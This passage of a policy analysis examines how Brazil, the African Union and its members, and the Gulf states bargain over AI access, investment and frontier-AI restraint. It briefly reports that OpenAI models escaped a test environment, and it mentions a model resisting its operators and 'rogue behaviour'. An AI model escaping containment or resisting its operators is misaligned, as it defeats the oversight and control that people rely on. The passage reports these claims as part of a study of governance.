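Brazil's diplomacy has had similar aims. When it chaired the G20 in 2024, it treated AI mainly as an issue of inclusion, development and work. At the UN in September 2025, Lula said that he had sent Congress bills to encourage competition in digital markets and attract sustainable data centres, and that Brazil was relying on multilateral governance to reduce the risks of AI. At the Indian summit in February 2026, he warned that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few amounts to domination. Like the BRICS leaders in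 their passage on AGI, he was worried about who owns AI.

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, came from Senator Rodrigo Pacheco. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill would sort AI systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights, set different rules for each level of risk, and ban systems at the highest level. Vilela's examples of banned systems are those that predict crimes and weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. These bans apply to particular uses, so neither would cover a general-purpose model that could help someone design a pathogen.

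The bill would apply to foreign developers, at least on paper. The Senate's text defines a developer by what it puts on the market or into service, so a company in San Francisco that sold a model in Brazil would have duties there. If a general-purpose model posed a "systemic" risk, its developer would have to document tests and safeguards before selling it. Regulators could fine a company up to 50 million reais, around $10 million, for each violation. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but regulators could also suspend the system, and the developer would lose the Brazilian market.

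Two features limit what the bill could do about catastrophe. The senators defined systemic risk by its impact on fundamental rights. That definition might cover mass death, but it does not direct anyone to test for it. They also exempted research and testing done before a system reaches the market. A developer could therefore build a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking the law, as long as it did not sell the model in Brazil.

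The bill has moved slowly since then. It reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023), and a special committee held twelve hearings between May and September (summarised in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The government added a companion bill to create a national system of AI regulators. A commentary in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that the framework as drafted might create legal uncertainty instead of the certainty it was meant to provide. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said that deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*,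 2026).

On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) contrasts Brazil's debate with the late-September meeting at which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ruled out regulating AI. But Brazilian legislators were mostly discussing different dangers from those that worried the Security Council. In June a Chamber committee approved a separate bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that experts and officials at an August debate wanted the main bill to protect journalism and copyright without blocking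 innovation.

### What Brazil has done with its leverage

Brazil used access to its market as leverage before it had an AI law. In July 2024 the data protection authority banned Meta from training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to refuse. The same month, the Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's social network X, which had defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied, paid its fines and returned in October.

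Both cases pass all three steps of the test, and more clearly than the Grok case, because Brazil alone made the demands and the companies met them. The Meta case even involved a limit on training, but the authority imposed it to protect personal data, and Meta could keep building the same model with posts from other countries.

Brazil also risked retaliation for this kind of pressure. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Two months later Lula's government still sent Congress its digital competition bill, which would give the competition authority more power over large platforms and impose new duties on those of "systemic relevance". Deputies were still negotiating the bill on 17 November 2026, when Motta expected the vote to slip by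 another week (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*).

Brazil's electricity, nearly nine-tenths of it from renewable sources, also appeals to technology companies that have promised to cut emissions. In September 2025 the government offered to suspend federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, owners had to reserve at least 10 percent of their computing capacity for the Brazilian market, put the equivalent of 2 percent of their equipment purchases into research in Brazil, run on clean or renewable energy and use little water. The offer was a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress turns it into law, so investors could not be sure it would last.

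The conditions are good evidence of what the government wanted, because it chose them itself and could withhold the tax break. In a 200-megawatt data centre, a tenth of the capacity would run some 11,000 to 15,000 current AI chips, a useful amount for universities and local companies. The government set no conditions on what owners could train on the other nine-tenths. It could have refused the tax break to anyone who trained a frontier model there without outside testing, which would have had little effect on the ordinary cloud services that most data centres provide.

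Brazil's rare earths give it less influence over AI developers. It has the largest known reserves after China but mines very little of them, and the metals are used mainly in magnets for motors, disk drives and cooling fans, not in AI chips. The American government wants them because it depends on China for its supply. In August 2025, as the new tariff took effect, the finance minister, Fernando Haddad, suggested that critical minerals could be part of a deal with Washington, while Lula insisted that Brazil process its minerals at home instead of exporting ore. They were bargaining over tariffs and industry and, like Congo with its cobalt quotas, made no demand about AI.

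### Whether Brazil is a third type

One reading of this record is that Brazil restrains companies at home to protect rights and competition but seldom mentions catastrophe. It would then fit neither the view that states will choose access nor the view that they will restrain developers. The Meta and X cases support this reading, as do the main subjects of debate on the AI bill.

Congress deserves less credit than this reading implies, because neither the AI bill nor the competition bill had become law by mid-November 2026. A court and a regulator imposed most of the restraints, using older laws. Their demands were also for protection, as in the Grok case. When Brazil offers data-centre sites or speaks through BRICS, it asks for much the same things as India: computing power, investment and a seat in the forums where others make the rules. Brazil differs mainly in having been more willing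 to confront American companies.

That readiness weakens the explanation that states without frontier AI say so little about catastrophe because they fear losing investment or angering Washington. Brazil took that risk over elections, speech and privacy, and could presumably have taken it over dangerous AI models if its leaders had thought them as urgent.

The appeals of September 2026 gave Lula an easy opportunity to show such concern. Brazil's position on Finland and Norway's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is unclear. Jahangir and Hendrix mention Brazil only as a signatory of the general declaration on multilateralism that India also signed. The October election is unlikely to have changed the country's stance yet, because the next presidential term begins on 5 January 2027. BRICS membership does not prevent a government from joining the Call, since the United Arab Emirates, a BRICS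 member, signed it.

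## What the African Union and its members have asked for

South Africa, another BRICS member, also signed the Call, as did Kenya. Both belong to the 55-state African Union, which has asked mainly for money, skills and a place in international talks. Its members disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is.

### The Union's strategy

Member states' ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. It covers 2025 to 2030, with the first two years set aside for writing national strategies and raising money, a review in 2027, and the core projects starting in 2028. The strategy therefore still guides the Union's work in 2026.

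Most of the recommendations are for members to train specialists, collect data, build data centres and bring AI into farming, health care and schools. The drafters want African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, because they think the continent would otherwise not control the result. They also seek access by asking foreign partners for help with computing power, data and skills, but they do not name a sum.

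They also demand to be included in AI governance discussions, and they identify practical obstacles. Most of the meetings take place in rich countries that are expensive to travel to, and some of the discussions are too technical for the officials who attend. The drafters recommend training diplomats, agreeing on common African positions before major events, and bidding to host some of them in Africa.

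The document gives little space to severe risk. It lists ten main risks, including discrimination, job losses, disinformation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge, but none is a catastrophe. About two of its sixty-odd pages cover safety and security, and they describe a safe and secure system as one that intruders cannot enter and that leaks no data. A model that resisted its own operators would still meet this description if intruders could not enter it and it leaked no data.

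In the same pages, the drafters come closer to describing a catastrophe when they discuss weapons. They warn that a military AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to raise its guard in response to the other until the prediction came true. Elsewhere they recommend that the African Union Commission, the Union's executive, lead Africa's part in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but they do not say what the Commission should argue for.

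A few of the proposed institutions could be useful for frontier safety anyway. They include a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence to study risks to computer networks, elections and critical infrastructure. If developers gave the centre early access to their models, its staff could also learn to test for dangerous capabilities.

### The $60 billion fund

In Kigali on 4 April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 African states promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to the text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Democratic Republic of Congo is not on the list of signatories. The fund would combine public, private and philanthropic money and spend it on infrastructure, companies, training and research. According to an analysis on allAfrica, it aims to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000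 jobs a year by 2030.

Sixty billion dollars is about 1.8 percent of the continent's yearly output, based on the $3.4 trillion figure in the Union's Strategy. It would be affordable over a decade if many governments and investors contributed. But the signatories did not say how much each would pay, or by when, and it is unclear whether anyone has paid anything. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* welcomed the ambition but called the text "very, very fluffy in parts".

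Later proposals have been smaller. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative with private partners at a forum in Nairobi. They hope to raise $1 billion a year for ten years, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). That total would be a sixth of the sum in the Kigali declaration. By October the Bank and UNDP were preparing to start work in five countries, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*.

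The job forecasts suggest that nobody has worked out in much detail what the money would buy. The bank and its partners think their $10 billion could contribute to 25 million jobs by 2035, or one for every $400. If the Kigali fund created 500,000 jobs a year for five years, each would cost $24,000. The forecasts may use different definitions, since "contribute to" can cover jobs that depend mostly on other spending, but this is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold gap.

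In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another fund, of $10 billion within a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Morocco's government plans a $256 million fund to back startups and develop AI at home instead of importing it (Whitehead 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*). All of these are targets or plans, whereas the University of Cape Town already has the much smaller grant for its computing centre.

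The Kigali signatories gave severe risk even less attention than the Union had. In their preamble they cite the outcomes of the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, but none of their seven groups of commitments addresses the dangers of frontier AI raised at Bletchley. They do want safeguards against harm, and they endorse an African scientific panel to study AI's risks and opportunities. The panel might eventually give African governments an assessment of frontier models that did not come from the developers.

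The signatories also promised an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, which could give them leverage. Schools, hospitals and tax offices in 52 countries could together buy enough that AI companies would want to keep their business, and governments could refuse to buy any model that outside evaluators had not tested. The signatories intend to use this buying power to help African suppliers grow.

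### Four members at the UN

The African Union advised its members to agree on common positions, but the advice seems to have had little effect on their positions on frontier AI by September 2026, when Nigeria, South Africa, Congo and Kenya each took a different one.

South Africa came closest to demanding restraint. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, warned that AI could have "a devastating impact" without a framework to guide its operation, development and spread (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). He pointed out that technology companies themselves had called for a slowdown because of uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour". Rules on development would apply to the labs building AI, whereas most of what African governments have asked for concerns how people use it afterwards. South Africa also wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement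 committing states to develop such a framework (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). The statement would not have committed them to any particular limit.

Two days after Nkosi's remarks appeared, the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, gave South Africa's main address and emphasised inclusion and industry instead. He said that Africa "must have a stake" in the rules on AI, and tied this to the continent's minerals and its need to process more of them at home (Jahangir and Hendrix). He also wanted Africa to have a role in managing those minerals, according to Executive Digest's *África do Sul reivindica para África um papel na definição das regras* (2026). A government can want these things as well as a slowdown, but Nkosi's warning would be stronger evidence of South Africa's priorities if Lamola had repeated it.

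The main evidence of Kenya's position is President William Ruto's signature on the Call. The signatories want tighter control "without widening the gap between countries in access", according to the text published by Finland's president. Ruto therefore did not have to choose between safety and the investment Kenya was seeking at the Nairobi forum.

Congo asked for access and inclusion. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". She backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a proposed fund for capacity building, and connected AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt.

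Nigeria was the most openly sceptical about the danger. President Tinubu refused to give in to "paranoia", but the same address contained a good argument for taking foreign AI seriously. He said that no nation can protect itself completely from dangers that persist beyond its borders, and gave terrorism, organised crime, cyberattacks and illicit finance as examples, according to the text from Premium Times. He did not include AI, although his government had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

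Tinubu also demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with a veto for as long as other permanent members have one. This demand concerned world politics in general, but meeting it would let two African governments block or bargain over any binding resolution on AI. Kashifu Inuwa, the head of Nigeria's technology agency, asked more directly for inclusion in AI. He urged world leaders to ensure new technologies expand people's abilities instead of deepening inequality, according to Ajasa (2026), in *UNGA 81*.

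How much Nigeria would lose from a slowdown depends on whose forecast is right. The IMF estimates that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, while the World Bank says AI could bring developing countries a century of development in a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills (Dunya News). The IMF's figure comes to about 0.4 percent a year, and under the extended version of Jones's model, a poor country should accept an extinction risk of no more than about 0.13 percent a year for a gain of that size. If normal growth is 2 percent, the World Bank's figure implies an extra 18 percent a year, and the acceptable risk rises to 6 percent. Tinubu's optimism is therefore much easier to defend on the World Bank's forecast, though the IMF's would also justify it for someone who thinks the risk is close to zero.

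### Whether frontier risk distracts from present harms

Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, objects that global safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore harms that already occur in Africa. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, the think tank lists targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections among these harms. Its researchers want developers to be accountable for such harms from a system's design until well after its release.

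This argument has some force because African governments have few people who can follow technical negotiations. An official who spends a month on loss of control cannot spend it on faked election videos. A faked video can start a riot this year, but nobody knows whether or when a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

But Africa faces the danger too. An engineered disease would be especially deadly where hospitals are already short of beds and staff. In 2021, before the current chatbots existed, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control and to make this a principle of human rights law. The principle would cover superintelligence, though that was not the Commission's main concern. Wiaterek and colleagues' economic argument for investing in safety also applies to African governments.

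The two agendas also overlap. A law that made developers accountable from design to monitoring would force them to keep records, report incidents and answer a regulator's questions, all of which would help with frontier risk. The overlap is partial because testing for weapons-related abilities also requires access to a model before its release.

African demands for inclusion strengthen the case for studying frontier risk. If African governments leave the subject to others, they will have little to contribute when developer states write the rules, and may again receive standards they did not help write. The complaint that frontier risk is a distraction is therefore most persuasive as advice on how to divide a small budget, and does not justify neglecting frontier safety altogether.

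### Minerals as leverage

The Union's Strategy lists natural resources, along with Africa's large market and young population, among the strengths the continent can use to promote responsible AI. Congo is the best test of whether natural resources can be used this way. It supplied about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt before it restricted exports, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

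Foreign companies control much of Congo's cobalt mining. CMOC of China, Glencore of Switzerland and Eurasian Resources Group hold the largest export quotas. Congo exports cobalt mainly as a hydroxide that needs further refining, most of which happens in China. The Congolese government can stop shipments at the border, but once they leave, it has little say over who gets the finished metal.

Congo can also use its cobalt quotas to change who exports. In June 2026 its minerals regulator announced that companies would forfeit any export rights they had not used in the first half of the year and that these would go to a state-controlled entity, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). The yearly limit of 96,600 tonnes has also pushed miners towards Western buyers, according to Ncube's *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (2026).

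On 30 November 2026 Congo returned to a complete ban on cobalt exports, again to support prices, and the regulator promised to review it after four months. MiningMX puts exports for the first nine months of the year at 61,441 tonnes, about 58 percent less than in the same period of 2024. The price of cobalt hydroxide had more than quadrupled under the restrictions, then fallen by almost half from its peak in April.

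At four times the old price, the smaller tonnage would bring in roughly 1.7 times the old revenue, but at twice the old price it would bring in only about 85 percent. Congo can therefore profit from restricting exports while prices stay high, but a long political embargo would probably become expensive. It would also help Indonesia, the second-largest producer, and encourage manufacturers to use recycled cobalt or cobalt-free batteries.

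A cobalt embargo would be a clumsy way to influence AI developers. Much of the world's cobalt goes into batteries for electric vehicles, phones and laptops (ABC News, *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries*, 2026). Data centres need batteries for backup power but can use types without cobalt, and chips contain very little of it. Carmakers would suffer first and would ask their governments to restore the supply. For the embargo to work, those governments would then have to accept limits on AI in return.

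Other African minerals are used more directly in computing hardware than cobalt is. Data centres use large amounts of copper. Congo and Zambia mine it, but so do Chile and many other countries. South Africa produces most of the world's ruthenium, a metal used in hard disks. Congo and Rwanda mine much of the tantalum that goes into small electronic components. If several of these countries acted together, they could cause more trouble for server makers than Congo could with cobalt, although Congo and Rwanda have been on opposite sides of a war.

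Processing more minerals in Africa, as both Lamola and Tinubu want, would add to this leverage because the exporting country could then choose who received the finished metal. It would require years, a great deal of electricity, and investors, who might hesitate to build a refinery in a country that often stopped exports.

Congo's December 2025 minerals partnership with the United States gives American investors the first chance to bid on designated mining projects and promotes investment in mines and infrastructure. The terms ABC News describes include neither AI safety nor access to chips or models. Congo signed the partnership in the same month as a US-brokered peace agreement with Rwanda, and help in ending that conflict was probably worth more to the government than anything it could have asked for on AI.

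The state's new share of the export quotas would let Congo bargain more precisely than it could with an embargo. Once exports resume, Congo could reserve some of that cobalt for buyers from countries that pay into the capacity-building fund Suminwa supports. The United States and China both want the metal, so each would have a reason to consider the offer. Congo could also require both countries to accept outside testing of frontier models, but its ministers have not publicly proposed either condition.

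## What the Gulf states have asked for

The Gulf monarchies have traded electricity, land and money for AI chips since May 2025. They probably have more to trade than any other states without frontier AI, apart from chip suppliers such as South Korea. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plentiful energy and desert to build on, and they and Qatar own enormous investment funds. Bahrain has much less money, but it is the only one of the four to have signed both recent appeals for control of frontier AI.

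### Chips, power and money

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42, a company backed by Abu Dhabi, would build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026).

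Six months later, Washington allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At current chips' power consumption, running either company's full allowance would take about 45 to 65 megawatts, roughly a twentieth of the power planned for Stargate UAE. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, seventeen times its allowance. In July 2026 Washington relaxed its restrictions on the Emirates, but only for organisations it had approved.

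Construction is far behind the announcements. By 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts, which is 4 percent of the planned total. Engineers were about to start testing the equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna will soon deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

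Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Some of its systems, which use AMD chips, were serving customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain and Nvidia announced another 84 megawatts, to come in stages from late 2026. An unnamed American customer will get 50 megawatts of that, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI has also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

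War has complicated these plans. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a plan to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with their own air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. The two buildings are finished, so the plan appears not to have stopped the first phase.

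The Gulf governments have promised investment in return. The White House put the Emirates' planned investment in the United States at $1.4 trillion over ten years and Saudi Arabia's at $600 billion, which the crown prince later raised to almost $1 trillion. Qatar and Bahrain announced smaller packages, of about $243 billion and $17 billion. These totals include aircraft, energy and much else, so they are a poor measure of spending on AI.

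Gulf funds also invest directly in developers, which gives developers that need large sums a reason to listen to them. The Emirati fund MGX owns part of OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund bought into Anthropic in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion at the same time (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

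The Emirates and Saudi Arabia pass the first two steps of the test for access and part of the third. They asked for chips and offered sites and capital, and the United States licensed exports that it had restricted. But Washington also had its own reasons to agree. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States has to build more computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, and calls the Gulf the main place where this is happening. If that is right, Gulf bargaining helped speed up frontier AI, and a Gulf state that withheld its sites could slow it a little.

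### Who set the conditions

Almost all the known conditions came from Washington and bind the Gulf side.

| Agreement | Condition | Who set it | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, May 2025 | Keep chips from reaching unauthorised users, and check who the customers are | The two governments jointly | The Emirates and G42 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, May 2025 | Reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers | The two governments jointly | The Emirates and G42 |
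| Abu Dhabi campus, May 2025 | Build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates | United States | The Emirates |
| Chip licences, November 2025 | Meet security and reporting requirements | United States | G42 and Humain |
| Relaxed export rules, July 2026 | Obtain American approval as a buyer | United States | Emirati organisations |

The Commerce Department presents the safeguards on the campus as Emirati commitments, but they address an American concern that advanced chips would end up in China. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirati ambassador in Washington welcomed the November licences as a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

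None of these conditions is about how dangerous a model may be. They could still help with restraint, because a host that checks who rents its chips could also ask what the customer is training. Reports to Washington might reveal a very large training run as well as a missing shipment. It is hard to judge how much the conditions would help, since the detailed requirements do not seem to be public. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute raised the idea of publishing them.

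The United States can also tighten the terms again. The Commerce Department completed a new AI export rule in November 2026 (Combs 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). Hancock describes how members of Congress used the upheaval at Nvidia after its chief executive resigned to push for stricter control of chip exports. Sam Winter-Levy told her that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to watch more closely how customers use the chips. G42 and Humain will need many more licences to carry out their plans, so their governments have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

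### Whether a Gulf host or investor has asked for safety

The official announcements of 2025 and the press coverage of late 2026 deal with power, money and chip security. They contain no known case of a Gulf host or investor asking a developer for a safety condition. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because investors negotiate most of their terms in private. A proper search would have to cover company filings and any public investment contracts.

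Such a condition would be easy to write. The Emirates could require any company that trains a frontier model on the campus to let independent evaluators examine the model before release. A Gulf fund could ask for the same before joining OpenAI's financing round. OpenAI would find this hard to reject on principle, because in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

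In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company. He was worried about authoritarian governments benefiting from AI, and he wanted any investment to be purely financial. If developers insist on that, a fund may have trouble attaching any conditions, including ones about safety. But a fund that expects to be asked for more money can still make its wishes known informally.

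A host country has the most influence over a tenant before it builds. Once it has paid for the buildings and power plants, it loses money every month they stand empty, so the tenant can threaten to leave. But by then the tenant would find it hard to leave, because moving tens of thousands of chips is slow and few other sites have enough electricity. On the Abu Dhabi campus, 96 percent of the planned power capacity was still unbuilt in December 2026, so the Emirates still had most of this influence.

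### What the four states signed

The foreign ministers of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed Finland and Norway's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not among the first signatories. Finland's president left the text open to other leaders, so the absence of these two states does not prove that they objected. They may have been undecided, or the organisers may not have reached them in time.

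In November Bahrain also signed the Paris Call, which explicitly mentions loss of control and calls for more from both companies and governments. Bahrain was the only Gulf state among the nine governments listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency published the same text under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

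A week later the Emirates and Qatar joined the United States and seven other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which is directed against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is closer to the American conditions on chips than to the two appeals on frontier AI.

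| State | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | – | Signed |
| Bahrain | Signed | Signed | – |
| Qatar | – | – | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – |

The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) appeared on 10 November, the day after the Paris Call. The declaration concerned children, as the headline indicates, and France was associated with two such texts that day. The report could be misread as saying that the Emirates also signed the Paris Call.

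The more likely document is the Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), which is mainly about children's health, education and rights, and partly about their safety online. Al Bayan's *نيابة عن رئيس الدولة.. نورة الكعبي تشارك في منتدى باريس للسلام 2026* (2026) reports that an Emirati minister, Noura Al Kaabi, affirmed her country's support for it in Paris. The other possibility is the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on safer AI for children, which fits the phrase "AI safety" better and commits its supporters to independent research. In either case, the Emirates endorsed protection for children, which is different from limits on what developers may build.

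### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that signing required little of the Emirates. The Call for Control has no deadlines or penalties, and the Emirates did not have to cancel any buildings or turn away any tenants. The person who signed also does not make the chip deals. Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed signed as foreign minister, while his brother Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and heads the AI council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi, spoke for the campus when the two presidents unveiled it.

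If signing carried no burden, though, all four states would probably have signed everything. The differences between them may exist because signing would burden some slightly more than others. In the Paris Call, governments and companies commit to strict safety standards throughout a model's life, overseen by national authorities. That could eventually mean work for the Emirates, which has its own AI companies and a huge campus to fill. It would mean much less work for Bahrain, which has no AI project of that size.

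The Emirates' absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence that the country has changed its mind. Only five of the twenty states whose leaders or ministers signed in September appear on the November list, and Germany, Singapore and Kenya are also missing.

A second explanation is that signing protects access to Western partners. This explains the San Francisco Declaration well, since in it the Emirates and Qatar promised the United States the kind of care with technology that it demands from chip buyers. It is a weaker explanation for the Call for Control, because the United States did not sign that text and its government rejects global governance of AI. Signing could hardly have helped the Emirates get more chips, and if anything it carried a small risk of annoying the United States, which licenses them.

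The Emirates have other Western partners. On 20 October they agreed to deepen their defence ties with France and to cooperate on energy and AI (Rahman and Rose, 2026, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*). If they wanted to please France, supporting the Paris Call three weeks later was an obvious way to do so, but they did not support it. They may have judged that supporting a declaration on children would please France just as much and commit them to less.

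The third explanation is that these governments are afraid of what frontier AI might do. They have some reason to be, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment two months before the Call for Control, and an escaped model could end up running in a country that hosts a lot of computing power. Bahrain signed two appeals within seven weeks, including the one that names loss of control, although neither was likely to do much to help it get chips.

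Bahrain may have had a diplomatic motive as well. It holds an elected seat on the Security Council in 2026 and 2027, and the Council discussed frontier AI two days after the Call came out. A small state with a temporary seat can raise its standing by joining an early initiative on a new subject, whether or not its leaders fear frontier AI.

The Emirates' response to Iran shows how they act when they take a danger seriously. If Reuters' sources are right, they were willing to redesign a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, put parts of it underground and pay for air defences, even though this could delay the project. They have accepted no comparable expense or delay to guard against dangerous AI models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Iran had already hit data centres in the Emirates, while no AI system has caused a disaster there.

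A government that keeps building may still be worried, because it may expect the chips to go to a neighbour if it turns them away. That expectation is reasonable in the Gulf, where the Emirates and Saudi Arabia compete for the same American customers. But it does not explain why a host government would leave out conditions that would barely burden it.

On balance, the Emirates' signature on the Call is best explained by how little signing required of them, and the San Francisco Declaration by the wish for access. Bahrain's record gives somewhat more support to real concern about risk, but a few signatures from a state with little AI to regulate aren't conclusive evidence.

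### Conduct that would tell them apart

A safety condition that no Western partner had requested would be the best evidence of fear. If the Emirates barred future tenants from training a frontier model on the campus without outside testing, they would risk losing business to Saudi Arabia and gain no chips. Neither of the other explanations predicts this. The evidence would be stronger if the condition required independent evaluators, because a demand that Emirati officials inspect the models might be an attempt to obtain the technology.

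Funding safety work would also be evidence that a Gulf state wants to reduce risk. The Call's signatories want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. One percent of the $2.5 billion that Humain hopes to raise would be $25 million, about six times the grant for the University of Cape Town's computing centre and enough to start a serious testing institute. A government that signed only because it was easy will not provide such money. If a Gulf government pays only after Britain or the United States asks it to, its more likely motive would be access.

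American opposition would be the clearest test of whether a government signed the Call out of fear of AI or to secure access to it. The signatories also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify that developers meet them. If the White House asked its partners to stay away from those talks, a government that had signed to protect its access would comply, and one that had signed because doing so required nothing of it would probably do the same. If Bahrain or the Emirates took part anyway, they would be taking a real risk, because they depend on American air defences against Iran.

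If Saudi Arabia joins the Call, the timing could also clarify its position. Joining after Washington had granted Humain the licences it wants might suggest that Saudi Arabia had stayed away to avoid offending Washington. If it joined while those licences were still undecided, it would be taking a bigger risk than the Emirates took in September, when Washington had already relaxed its rules for them.

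## Joint texts on capacity and on control, and who signed them

Norway and Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 with the support of 20 countries and the European Commission, and within two months 32 states had signed. Far more governments have agreed to UN texts on capacity building, in which they ask almost nothing of developers. None of these texts legally binds a government or a company.

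| Text | Main requests | Kind of demand | Governments behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity resolution, July 2024 | Training, infrastructure and technology for developing countries | Access | UN General Assembly, without a vote |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Shared evidence, and talks open to every state | Inclusion and access | UN General Assembly, without a vote |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint research on frontier risks | Hardly a demand | 28 countries and the EU |
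| Call for Control, September 2026 | Testing before release, common standards, perhaps a new institution | Weak restraint, some access | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Weak restraint, some protection | 17 or 18 states |
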